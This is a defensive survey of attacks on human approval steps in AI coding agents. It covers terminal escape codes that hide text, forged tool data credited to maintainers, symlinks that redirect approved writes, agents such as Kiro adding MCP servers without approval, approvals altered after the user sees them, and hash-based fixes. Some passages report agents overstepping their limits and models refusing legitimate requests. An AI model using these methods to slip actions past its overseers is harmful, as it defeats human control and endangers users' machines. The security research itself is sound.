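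Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) applied the idea to Claude Code version 0.2.76, which did not filter the codes out of MCP tool descriptions or output. In the main demonstration, a tool returned several lines about the user's computers, one of them in white text on a white background. The user could not see that line, but the model read it and recommended downloading software from the attacker's server. The white text would be legible in a terminal with a dark background.

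Other codes avoid that limitation. An attacker can move the cursor back and print a harmless message over a malicious one, or clear the screen and add blank lines so that the missing text seems to have scrolled away. A terminal link can also display one web address and lead to another. Trail of Bits demonstrated these weaknesses in tool descriptions and output, outside the approval dialog. The weaknesses still affect approvals because people often read tool descriptions and output to decide whether a request makes sense.

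The open-source agent OpenClaw copied tool titles into approval prompts and permission logs without removing all control codes, according to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. An attacker who controlled a title could therefore change what the terminal displayed when the agent asked for permission. The flaw affected versions from 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24.

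NVD's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026), the US government's record of the same flaw, includes a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. The score reflects a small direct effect on OpenClaw and none on other systems. That is reasonable for a spoofed display, but the harm from a mistaken approval depends on the action approved. Neither record reports an attack on a real user.

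OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by cleaning tool titles where they enter the program and removing a wider range of codes, because the previous filter had recognized only some of them. Trail of Bits proposes a simpler rule that needs no list of codes. Every escape sequence that modern terminals recognize begins with the same byte, so an agent can replace that byte with a visible placeholder in any text it did not write itself. The text loses its colors, which is a minor loss, but invisible Unicode characters and ordinary padding still get through.

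Misleading links need a separate fix. Anthropic says that since 26 August 2026, Claude Code has shown certain links as plain text, including those whose destination contains a control character or starts with an invisible character. This does not cover a link that displays a trusted website's address but leads to an ordinary address elsewhere.

### Terminals and graphical editors

In a terminal, the agent's explanations, the output of its tools and the approval dialog usually appear in the same font, in one continuous column. Checkmarx compared Claude Code in a terminal with Copilot Chat in VS Code and found the dialog much easier to distinguish in the graphical interface, so it advises people to consider agents with richer interfaces. But Checkmarx based the comparison on screenshots and did not test whether people using a graphical editor catch more hidden commands.

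A graphical editor can help by placing the dialog in a separate panel, keeping the answer buttons away from the command and marking where text has been cut off. It also normally displays terminal control codes as characters instead of executing them, which is why Trail of Bits recommends inspecting a tool's code in an editor. But a scrolling panel can hide the end of a long command as easily as a terminal window can hide the beginning.

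Richer formatting also gives an attacker more to imitate. A terminal dialog made of plain characters has few visual features that show it is genuine, while a graphical one can have panels, icons and code blocks. People may learn to trust those features, and an attacker could reproduce some of them if the interface renders injected Markdown or HTML. The advantage of a graphical editor therefore depends on keeping outside text from controlling the layout. The most dependable way to do that is to have a separate component draw the dialog.

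## True commands presented with false reasons

A dialog can show the whole command in a protected part of the screen and still lead a person to approve something harmful if the agent's reason for the command is false. In the cases so far, injected text hid a command or dictated how the agent described it. An agent can also report its reasoning accurately and be wrong because an attacker planted a false fact in what it read. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies one way to do this, agent data injection, which disguises an attacker's text as information from the agent's own tools, such as the name of a comment's author. The agent then continues the user's task using the false information.

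### Data a tool vouches for and data anyone can write

The email record that a mail tool returns to an agent includes the sender and message ID, which the mail service fills in, and the subject and body, which the sender writes. Choi and colleagues call the fields filled in by the service trusted data, because a tool or the agent generates such data by its own logic. They call the subject and body untrusted data, because an attacker can put anything there. Trusted data also includes a person's role in a software project and the history of the agent's tool calls and their results.

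People rely on this distinction when they instruct an agent. For example, telling it to "apply only the maintainer's fix" is a sensible precaution if the agent can tell which comments come from a maintainer (someone who runs the project).

Two formulas describe how an attack can go wrong for the user. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and X the attacker's text. U ‖ X means that X sits inside the untrusted data, and ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output. In ordinary instruction injection,

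LLM(I, (T, U ‖ X)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ X, (T, U)),

so the model behaves as if X had been part of its instructions. In agent data injection,

LLM(I, (T, U ‖ X)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ‖ X, U)),

so the model behaves as if a tool had vouched for X. The left side is the same in both, since the attacker can write in the same places either way. A defense that only stops models from obeying text in emails and comments does nothing about the second formula, because X never has to act as an instruction.

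The confusion arises from how models read records. Delimiters, such as quotation marks and brackets, show where one field ends and the next begins. An ordinary program applies exact rules to them. If someone types a quotation mark in a comment, the tool puts a backslash before it, and the program treats it as part of the comment. A language model receives the record as plain text and infers the boundaries from what such records usually look like, so it can still mistake a quotation mark with a backslash for the end of a field.

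Forged data may fool a model even when it uses the wrong character. GPT-5.2 accepted forged data in 41.8% of attacks that used quotation marks with backslashes and in 38.8% of those that used dollar signs instead. Having a complete structure mattered more than using the right character. Across six models, complete forged records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, while loose fake fields succeeded 11.8% to 20.0%.

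*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a similar finding for whole messages, which chat software labels as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which source the model attributes a passage to. In a test conversation about gardening, the probes put the probability that the model's reasoning was its own at 85% on average, and this average was still 85% after the researchers relabeled the whole conversation as user text.

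In another test, Ye and colleagues forged reasoning to make models comply with harmful requests. Removing the model's typical style from the forged reasoning, while keeping the argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Style, which an attacker controls, can therefore outweigh the label. These tests concern the source of whole messages, so they support the explanation for forged fields only by analogy.

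### A fix credited to a maintainer

Suppose a developer runs into an error discussed in a GitHub issue and asks a coding agent to apply the fix that the maintainer suggested there. An attacker has posted a comment in the issue that contains a fake comment from a maintainer, formatted the way GitHub's command-line tool prints comments. The fake comment recommends installing a certain package. The tool returns the attacker's text as a single comment, but the model reads part of it as a separate comment from the maintainer.

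When Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Code, the dialog showed the full installation command, with a description below it about installing the package "as suggested by maintainer". The description accurately summarized the agent's mistaken conclusion, and the same explanation appeared in the agent's reasoning, which was still on the screen. Codex and Gemini CLI were vulnerable too. By default, all three agents ask for approval before running shell commands.

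The developer asked for the maintainer's fix as a precaution, but this helps the attacker because the dialog appears to confirm that the agent found it. The dialog shows neither the real account name nor the original comment, so the developer would have to open the issue on GitHub to check. GitHub shows the real account name above each comment, and the invented comment appears there inside the attacker's.

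The same technique works on other records. ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender for an email, and Claude Code attributed an ordinary member's Slack message to the channel's administrator. Neither demonstration involved an approval, but an agent could later cite such a message as its reason when asking for one.

### A code review that never took place

Developers also ask agents to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and to merge it if it looks good. The agent normally reads the description first and then fetches the code. In this attack, the description contains text that imitates the agent's record of fetching the code and shows a harmless-looking change. The agent treats the code as already fetched, reviews the invented change and proposes merging the real one.

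In the demonstration, the invented change made a login page mask the password as the user typed it. The real change added a script to that page that would run in visitors' browsers. Claude Code's dialog showed the correct merge command and the description "Merge PR #6", but nothing about the code or the review. Above the dialog, the agent had already said that the pull request looked good and summarized the invented change.

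Removing the agent's description from the dialog would not have helped, because the false reason was in the conversation. A developer could discover the attack by reading the code on GitHub, but Choi and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of having an agent review it.

The one clue inside the agent is that its history contains no command to fetch the code. People are bad at noticing something missing from a long terminal history, but the harness has an exact record of which tools ran, so it could show in the dialog that the agent had not fetched the code for this pull request. This would contradict the false review without the harness having to analyze the code, though someone would first have to decide which steps each kind of action requires.

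This attack takes more preparation than the forged comment. Anyone who runs GitHub's tools can see how they print comments, but the markers around an agent's tool calls are usually hidden. The researchers extracted them from the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Jailbreaks do not always work.

#### Plain claims that code is safe

An attacker can also claim that someone has already checked the code, without forging any records. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes a study by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who used misleading pull request descriptions to hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated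 reviewers.

Attackers' persistence may explain much of the difference. Alexopoulos and colleagues refined their descriptions over repeated attempts and found that blunt ones could backfire by raising suspicion. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) notes that an attacker can practice against a project's publicly visible review settings, while the reviewer has one chance to catch the attack. A forged tool result may need less persuasion because the model treats it as its own finished work, not as a stranger's claim to assess.

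### How often forged data succeeds

Choi and colleagues confirmed that the two attacks on coding agents worked, but give no success rates for them. Their measurements come from separate tests. In one, six models answered questions such as "Who wrote the first comment?" about emails, calendar events, GitHub comments and other records in JSON, a common format for data from tools. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the forged value. The researchers also tested text summaries of web pages in which a fake button reused a real button's identifier. They used the same method to make browser agents click the wrong thing.

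| Model | Success on JSON records | Success on web page summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The models differ much less on JSON than on web pages. One likely reason is that the tools put backslashes before quotation marks in JSON, while the web summaries had no such protection, so an attacker could copy their delimiters exactly.

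The other test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks while reading content that contains attacks. The agents all ran on GPT-5.2. Without added defenses, 49.1% of 108 agent data injection attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary instruction injections.

That gap probably overstates how much safer agents are from ordinary injection. The 935 attacks came with the 2024 benchmark, so model developers have had time to train against similar ones. The researchers wrote the 108 new attacks themselves and knew the data format. Some of the new attacks also counted as successes when the agent only gave a wrong answer, such as an incorrect total, and no person reviewed the agents' actions. The 49.1% therefore does not estimate how often someone would approve a harmful command.

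### What the defenses achieved

The researchers repeated the agent test with existing defenses and with one that they built themselves, randomization.

| Defense | How it works | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | Has a model check whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
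| IsolateGPT | Plans the actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomization | Adds an unpredictable code to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps raw outside text from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with policies | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

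Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 86.5% with no defense to 36.5%. The agent completed 83.3% with randomization and 81.4% with Progent. The result for normal CaMeL is weak evidence about its design, because a bug made the software lose track of which data was untrusted.

The scanner flagged none of the 108 data injections, although it caught 326 of the 935 ordinary injections. It looks for text that resembles an instruction, but forged records resemble ordinary data.

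AlignmentCheck is the most relevant to approval dialogs because it can refer an action to a person. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred 14. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14 and gave unrelated reasons for the other 13. A person who investigated the stated reason and found nothing wrong might approve the attack with more confidence than before.

Randomization works because an attacker cannot predict the code that marks a genuine field. On JSON records, it cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 3.0%. In the agent test, the attacks that still worked mostly added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment to include in a total. Randomization needs named fields to attach the code to. The forged maintainer's comment in the Claude Code demonstration imitated plain text output, so randomization could stop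 it only if the tool returned comments in a structured format.

Removing every character that might pass for a delimiter also cut attack success on JSON to 0–3.0%. But this damages the web addresses and file paths that comments often contain, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%.

### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced the six that Choi and colleagues tested. The closest later evidence is mostly about related attacks.

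*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested fake user messages planted in tool output, with imitations of the markers that separate messages. In a simple test on everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and most of the other models carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did 72.5% of the time. The attacker could insert any characters, with no backslashes added, which makes the attack easier than it would be against many real tools.

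These attacks make text pass for an instruction, so they belong under the first formula. But they also show that newer models can misread forged structure, which is another reason to doubt that the 0.2% figure reflects general resistance to instruction injection.

Training against one kind of forgery may not protect against another. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist messages that merely sounded like a user's, but it remained vulnerable to fake markers in its own format. They had more success with a detector that compares each passage's true source with the source the model internally assigns to it. The detector separated attacks from clean data almost perfectly, but it detects only text that impersonates another participant in the conversation.

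Clear labels from the harness appear to help. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) tested ten models on pairs of nearly identical requests, where the model should carry out one and refuse the other. In some pairs, the only difference was whether a document came from a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. Without information about sources or permissions, the models handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs. With a source label on each document and a list of the user's permissions, they did so in 49%.

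Even when the labels gave both kinds of information, the models failed to carry out 37% of the requests they should have accepted, often because the material seemed sensitive.

### What the person can still verify

In the maintainer case, the dialog shows the real command, so the developer can see that it installs a package, look up who publishes that package and check whether the project's documentation mentions it, but they cannot check who recommended it. The merge dialog gives the person less to check, because the pull request number is correct and the dialog does not show the dangerous code. Both dialogs describe the action accurately, so a better description would not correct the person's false belief about why it is safe.

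In other tasks, an approval dialog can include information that helps the user spot a false reason. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent handling a refund for a damaged item. The platform's order record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that raises the amount to $1,074.99. A dialog that showed only the larger amount and the supposed policy would look reasonable. If it also showed the amount from the order record, the user would notice the discrepancy.

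This attack requires only a false claim about something the buyer has no authority to decide, without any forged record. In tests with five models, such claims succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defense and 15.4% of the time with a defense that restricted tool calls by policy. The defense made little difference because the agent used the tool the task required and only the value was wrong.

An explanation is useful when it points to something the person can easily check, but it leads to worse decisions when people rely on it instead of checking. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI system if they are easy to understand. However, a false reason such as "as suggested by maintainer" can also be easy to understand. A link to the comment, shown with an account name that the harness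 took directly from GitHub, would be more useful because an attacker could not forge the name by writing a comment.

Schlichtkrull's own experiment suggests that information about the source can be especially valuable, at least to models. In 60 scenarios, 19 models had to decide whether to pass misleading documents on to a user, and they passed them on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the time, depending on the model. For every model, a warning about the source reduced this rate more than a fact-check of the claim did. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 61.7% to 15.0% with a fact-check and to 1.7% with a source warning. The models are now old, and nobody has shown that people reading approval dialogs would respond the same way.

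The agent's explanation can still be useful when the agent has recognized a danger. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Straiker, describes an attack on Google's Antigravity in which a malicious email led the agent to collect private keys and upload them. The agent warned the user about a suspicious action when it proposed the commands directly, but when it put them in a script, the dialog showed only the script's name and location, without a warning. The agent named the real destination in its summary, but only after the files had left the computer.

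## Dialogs that name one action while another is carried out

A developer who ignores the agent's explanation and reads only the command can still approve the wrong action, because the dialog's text does not always determine what the computer does. A file name can lead to a different file, and someone can change a request after a person has approved it. These failures break the fourth condition for a meaningful approval, that the executed action A' equals the approved action A. Often even a careful reader could not detect the problem from the dialog.

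### File names that lead to other files

A symbolic link redirects a write to another file. Git stores these links with a project's other files, so downloading an attacker's project to a Mac or Linux computer recreates the attacker's links there. To determine where a write will go, a program has to resolve the path, which means following every link to the actual location.

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, tested six coding assistants with a project containing a link named `project_settings.json`. The link looked like an ordinary settings file but pointed to a sensitive file in the user's home folder. In the main demonstration, that file was the list of keys that allow remote login without a password. The project's README included an instruction to add a line to the settings file, and that line was the attacker's key. A developer who asked an assistant to set up the project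 could therefore give the attacker access to the computer, if it accepted remote logins.

| Assistant | What the user saw | When the write happened | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the edit | Before the user could respond | Fixed |
| Augment | No dialog and no undo button | Without asking | No fix announced |
| Claude Code | A question about editing `project_settings.json` | After approval | Newer versions warn the user |
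| Cursor | A diff with the link's path | After the user clicked "Accept" | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the edit | Before the buttons appeared | No fix announced |

In some tests, the link pointed to the startup file for zsh, a common shell. Commands in that file run whenever the user opens a terminal. Claude Code identified the settings file as a zsh configuration file in its reasoning, but its approval dialog named only `project_settings.json`. Augment also identified the file as a zsh configuration file, in its chat, and wrote to it anyway. Amazon Q identified the link in its reasoning before following it.

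In the forged-comment attack, the dialog showed the command correctly, but the agent's narration gave a false reason for it. Here the dialog left out the important fact and the narration included it, so a harness that dropped the model's words would have removed the user's only clue. But a model may not notice a link, and injected text can influence what it writes about one. The operating system is a better source because it can give the harness the real location every time.

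Augment also followed links when reading. Wiz pointed a link at a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project, then asked Augment about keys in the project. Augment displayed the file's contents in the chat without asking permission. Wiz does not report how many attempts any of these tests took, so the tests show that each assistant had the flaw but not how often an attack would succeed.

It is unclear when Claude Code was fixed. Wiz reported the problem on 14 February 2026 and lists version 2.1.42 as affected. Anthropic, which rejected the report as outside its threat model, later told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about links on 5 February in version 2.1.32. Since 2.1.42 is the later version, both accounts can be true only if that warning did not cover Wiz's case. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

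### An approved copy that changes the agent's configuration

Six weeks earlier, Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) had described an attack that uses a link to change the agent's own settings. A coding agent keeps a configuration file that lists its MCP servers and the command that starts each one. The agent runs these commands at startup, so anyone who can change the file can run code on the user's computer.

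The attacker's project contains an instruction file that coding agents read automatically. It describes what seems to be a documentation tool and asks the agent to copy a video into the documentation folder. The "video" is a text file with new settings, and the destination is a link to the agent's configuration. The user sees a command that copies one harmless-looking file to another and approves it. The copy overwrites the configuration, and the attacker's code runs the next time the user starts the agent.

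GhostApproval used the assistants' normal file-editing tools, while SymJack used the shell's copy command, which avoids the checks that agents apply to those tools. A careful user might notice an unfamiliar login key in a diff, but a copy command shows only file names. Many agents also keep some of their configuration inside the project folder, so the target can be there, where a warning about writes outside the project would not appear.

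The security company Adversa AI confirmed the attack on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, Grok Build and Codex CLI. Cursor asked for separate approval of MCP servers that a project defined, so the researchers overwrote the user's global configuration. Copilot warned about links that pointed outside the project, but the warning showed the link's name or path, not its target. Four vendors had replied by 27 May, and none accepted the report as a new vulnerability.

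According to Adversa AI's summary, the attack needs one approval on a developer's laptop. In the detailed Claude Code version, the user must approve two copies after agreeing to trust the folder. On servers that build and test software automatically, agents often run with approvals turned off, so the attack may need no approval there.

Claude Code 2.1.129 partly fixed the problem. Adversa AI writes that Claude Code now shows the real destination, but its own comparison of versions shows exceptions. For the global configuration file, the dialog shows the real target and a warning that it is sensitive. For the project's list of MCP servers, the dialog includes the same warning but still shows the link's path. If the link leads to a private login key, the main question contains no warning, and the `.ssh` folder that holds the key appears only in the option to always allow access to it.

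### Resolving the path before asking

Wiz recommends that agents resolve every link before building the dialog and clearly warn the user if the target is outside the project. "Edit `project_settings.json`?" would become something like "Edit `/home/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys`, outside this project?" Adversa AI recommends the same for shell commands that copy, move or redirect data into files, and also recommends that agents stop project files from enabling MCP servers. An agent should also warn the user when the target is one of its own configuration files, wherever that file is, since SymJack could succeed without targeting a file outside the project.

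According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor versions before 3.0 resolved the path to check that a write would stay inside the project, but when resolution failed, they fell back on the unresolved path and wrote without approval. In Wiz's account, however, the user clicked "Accept" first. Resolution can fail for innocent reasons, such as a target that does not exist yet, but an attacker may be able to cause a failure on purpose. An agent that cannot establish where a write will go should refuse it, or at least tell the user that the destination is unknown.

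A link can also change while the dialog is waiting for an answer. The harness therefore has to write to the location it showed the user and refuse to follow any link that has appeared since. Resolving the link again without comparing the results would send the write to the new target.

Software can find the destination of a simple copy command by reading its arguments, but this isn't reliable for a command that runs a script, because the script may choose its destinations while running. A sandbox can still block writes outside the project and to the agent's configuration, whatever the command looks like.

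### Agents that act before the user answers

Windsurf edited the file before it displayed "Accept" and "Reject", so resolving the path would not have helped its users. Amazon Q offered only an undo button. Undoing an edit restores the file, but by then the attacker may have logged in with the new key, or a terminal may have run the new startup commands. The fix is to keep the proposed change in memory or in a separate copy until the user approves it.

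Cursor had made a similar mistake in 2025. Users could reject a change that the AI suggested to the MCP configuration, but Cursor ran the newly added command immediately, as Tenable explains in its account of the flaw, CVE-2025-54135. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities.)

*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked Kiro, AWS's coding tool, to fetch a web page and follow its instructions. The developer approved Kiro's request to fetch the page. The page looked like ordinary technical documentation, but it contained hidden text that made Kiro add an MCP server to its own configuration file without requesting approval. In some cases, a pop-up then asked the user to approve the new configuration, but Kiro loaded it and ran the attacker's code whatever the user answered.

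The attack worked within one or two attempts. Fishbein argues that asking for a summary of a page would expose a user in the same way, but the developer in the demonstration had told Kiro to follow the page's instructions. That probably made the attack easier, because the hidden text seemed to be part of the task.

AWS told the researchers on 3 April 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE, but AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes what looks like the same weakness, a Kiro file-writing tool that could change files that can trigger code. AWS fixed it in version 0.11 and credits another company, Cymulate. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reported in 2025 that Kiro could add malicious MCP servers to its configuration without the developer's approval.

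A different attack, on ChatGPT's builder for workspace agents, could turn off the approval dialogs altogether. Zenity Labs found that when a logged-in user clicked a specially written link, the builder followed the instructions in the link. It created an agent, gave it access to applications the user had already connected, and changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask". The agent then ran without showing an approval dialog.

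OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after the report. Holding an action until the user answers would not have prevented this attack, because the builder had turned off the approval prompt. Text that an agent reads should therefore not be able to change the setting that requires approval, and the agent should be able to change it only if a person confirms the change somewhere the agent cannot reach.

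### Dialogs that omit arguments

A command's arguments often determine whether it is dangerous. When a dialog shows only the name of the program, such as the Windows command interpreter, the user learns almost nothing about what the program will do.

A web link can open Cursor and propose installing an MCP server, along with the command that starts it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*, the installation dialog did not show the command's arguments, so a user could click the link, examine the dialog and approve it without seeing the full command Cursor would run. Cursor added the arguments to the dialog in version 1.3.

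A year later, Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) showed that an attacker could still hide the arguments. Cursor displayed them in a box one line high, so a long run of tab characters could push the dangerous part past the right edge, leaving the user to see only a single harmless word. Adversa AI confirmed the flaw in version 3.9.8 on 15 July 2026. Cursor had closed the report as a duplicate, and its staff correctly identified the one-line box as the cause.

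The company also made an installation link look like a request to review a colleague's code. The dialog still showed that the user was installing an MCP server, so a careful reader could notice the discrepancy. The arguments missing from the dialog were a more serious problem because the reader had no sign of them. Wrapping the text onto several lines and marking long runs of blank space would fix the display.

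### Approvals that survive a change

In July 2025, Cursor had a flaw that let an attacker change an MCP server after the user had approved it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name rather than its command. In their attack, MCPoison, the attacker added a server with a harmless command to a shared project. After a colleague approved it, the attacker kept the name and replaced the command with one that gave remote access to the colleague's computer. Cursor then ran the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project.

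The original dialog was accurate, so reading it carefully would not have helped. But the attack requires more access than the ability to comment on a public project. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker must be able to change either the shared project or files on the victim's computer. A malicious colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account could do this.

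Since version 1.3, any change to the configuration brings up a new dialog. Charikov and colleagues found that even an added space triggers one. This rule is easy to enforce, but it makes users approve changes that have no effect, and they may eventually stop reading the dialogs.

Approving a whole folder allows even more. Before version 1.65.0 of the software behind Amazon Q, commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once a user trusted the project, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026).

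### Loopjacking

*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) gives a single name to cases in which a person approves action A and the product uses that approval to carry out a materially different action B. The difference may exist from the start, because the dialog shows only part of B, or it may arise after the person has seen an accurate description of A.

The definition requires that an attacker can cause the mismatch through a realistic route and cannot carry out B without the approval. The product's own code must apply the approval to B, and the tester must record the action that finally runs. These requirements exclude forged approvals and cases where someone is persuaded to approve a harmful action that the dialog shows in full.

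Kumar tested three products that seemed likely to fail and one that seemed likely to pass. In two of these tests, A was a simulated transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor, and B was one of 2,000 units to the attacker. The tools recorded the arguments they received but moved no money.

| Product | What the approver saw | What happened | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agno AgentOS | The 20-unit transfer | The 2,000-unit transfer ran in all seven qualifying versions | An exact comparison that Kumar added |
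| LangGraph Agent Server | The 20-unit transfer | The 2,000-unit transfer ran in 12 versions | A rule against changing a pending request |
| OpenClaw 2026.2.23 | Part of a shell command | The full command ran in 3 of 3 trials | The check added in version 2026.2.24 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The original action | Nothing ran in 6 of 6 attacks | The product's own comparison |

In Agno AgentOS, a system for running agents, one user could start a task that an administrator had to approve. After the administrator approved a transfer of 20 units, the first user resumed the task with new arguments for a larger transfer. Agno checked that the tool call's identifier matched the approved call but did not compare the arguments, so it made the larger transfer. The attack worked in all five trials on each of the seven versions tested, from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kumar knew of no fixed version as of 10 September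 2026.

Version 2.5.5 also made the larger transfer, but it let the user make it without any approval, so Kumar left that version out of the loopjacking results. Without this control, a product with no effective approval step would look like one whose approvals an attacker had hijacked.

In the test of LangGraph Agent Server, the change came earlier, while the request was still pending. An approver read the request to transfer 20 units, and another user then replaced it. When the approver pressed "approve", the server executed the replacement under the approver's permissions. This depended on a custom access policy that let the other user edit the shared task but not resume it. LangGraph supports such policies, but Kumar does not claim that they are the default. When the policy forbade the edit, the server executed the original transfer.

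OpenClaw's failure was closer to Cursor's missing arguments. Its approval request showed a fragment of a shell command but left out the arguments that determined what the command would do. Version 2026.2.24 compares the displayed text with the full list of arguments and rejects the request if they don't match.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can save a task while it waits for approval and resume it later. Kumar altered the saved action in three trials on each of two versions. The software blocked the altered action every time and ran unaltered actions correctly. Pausing and saving a task therefore does not cause loopjacking if the product keeps an exact record of the approved action and checks it.

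These results show how the tested versions behave in the tested setups. Kumar chose the products for their different designs, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common the flaw is. A script checked what the dialog contained and then gave the approval. This isolates the software's behavior but does not test whether a person would have noticed OpenClaw's odd fragment. One researcher ran all the tests, and nobody had independently repeated them.

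The specification of A2A, a shared standard for communication between agents, had the same ambiguity. It let agents accept new messages about a task while an approval was pending, but did not define which action the approval covered. In 2026 the project added a section that makes whoever builds the system or issues the approval responsible for defining this, and requires a check when the approval is used.

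### Tying the approval to a hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, its digest. The same text always produces the same digest, and with a secure function nobody has a practical way to find a different text that produces it. A harness can use this to detect a change between approval and execution:

1. It writes the proposed action in a standard form that includes every detail affecting the result.
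2. It builds the dialog from that form and stores the digest with the person's answer.
3. Just before execution, it writes the action that is about to run in the same form and computes a new digest.
4. It runs the action if the two digests match. If they differ, it refuses or asks again.

Suppose that the accounts in Kumar's example have four-digit numbers. The harness writes each transfer as eight digits, four for the amount and four for the account, so 20 units to account 5203 becomes 00205203. A toy hash function is enough to show the check. It starts with h = 0 and takes the digits d from left to right, each time replacing h by

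(31h + d) mod 997,

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. The successive values of h are 0, 0, 2, 62, 930, 916, 480 and 925. The harness stores 925 with the approval.

The attacker now changes the request to 2,000 units for account 8816, which the harness writes as 20008816. The values are 2, 62, 925, 759, 606, 848, 367 and 416. The harness does not make the transfer, because the last value, 416, differs from the approved request's value, 925. A harness that checked only the request's identifier would have made the transfer, because the attacker did not change the identifier.

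The toy function would not stop a determined attacker, because it has only 997 possible digests. For example, a transfer of 2,000 units to account 5309 also produces 925. The widely used SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, or about 10⁷⁷, which makes finding a match infeasible.

A matching digest shows that the action is the same, but not that the approval is still valid. Kumar recommends recording who requested the action, who approved it, which task it belongs to and when the approval expires. The record should also contain a number that the harness accepts only once, so that one approved payment cannot be repeated. Lecture slides from UT Austin follow the same design, which rejects an action if its digest has changed or its number has already been used.

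The stored digest needs protection too, because an attacker who can edit the approval record can replace the digest as easily as the action. The harness can keep the record where the agent cannot write, or compute the digest with a secret key.

#### What belongs in the hash

A digest can detect changes only in the details it includes. In the GhostApproval attacks, the request to edit `project_settings.json` did not change between the dialog and the write, so a digest of that text would have matched. The harness has to resolve the path before computing the digest and include the real location. For a command that runs a script, it should also include the script's contents, because otherwise the attacker can change the script and keep its name.

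Kumar also notes that the working folder, changes to environment variables and redirections can alter a shell command's effect. The harness has to compute the second digest after it has filled in defaults, expanded abbreviations and merged any updates, because a step that runs after the digest is computed can still change the action. If the dialog leaves out a detail that the hash includes, the harness will still execute something the person never saw.

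In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) measured how much this kind of protection covers. Wang gave Claude Code 2.1.197 ordinary tasks, with no injected instructions, in projects set up so that an approval might lead to more than its wording suggested. Each test had 19 or 20 valid runs. Wang then replayed the recorded actions through a prototype that ties each approval to a keyed digest of the permission, the agent, the session and an expiry time.

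| What happened after the approval | Without the prototype | With the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A new session used a saved permission | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An approved test command read a file that the permission did not mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| An approved Git command saved an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

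The prototype stopped every reuse by a different agent or session. It is debatable whether all of these reuses were failures, because Wang assumes that an approval covers only the agent and session that received it. Someone who chooses "always allow" may well want the approval to apply to later sessions. Wang had also written the saved permission into the settings in advance, rather than carrying it over from a real earlier session. In six live tests, the prototype blocked every reuse, but none of the sessions then finished its task.

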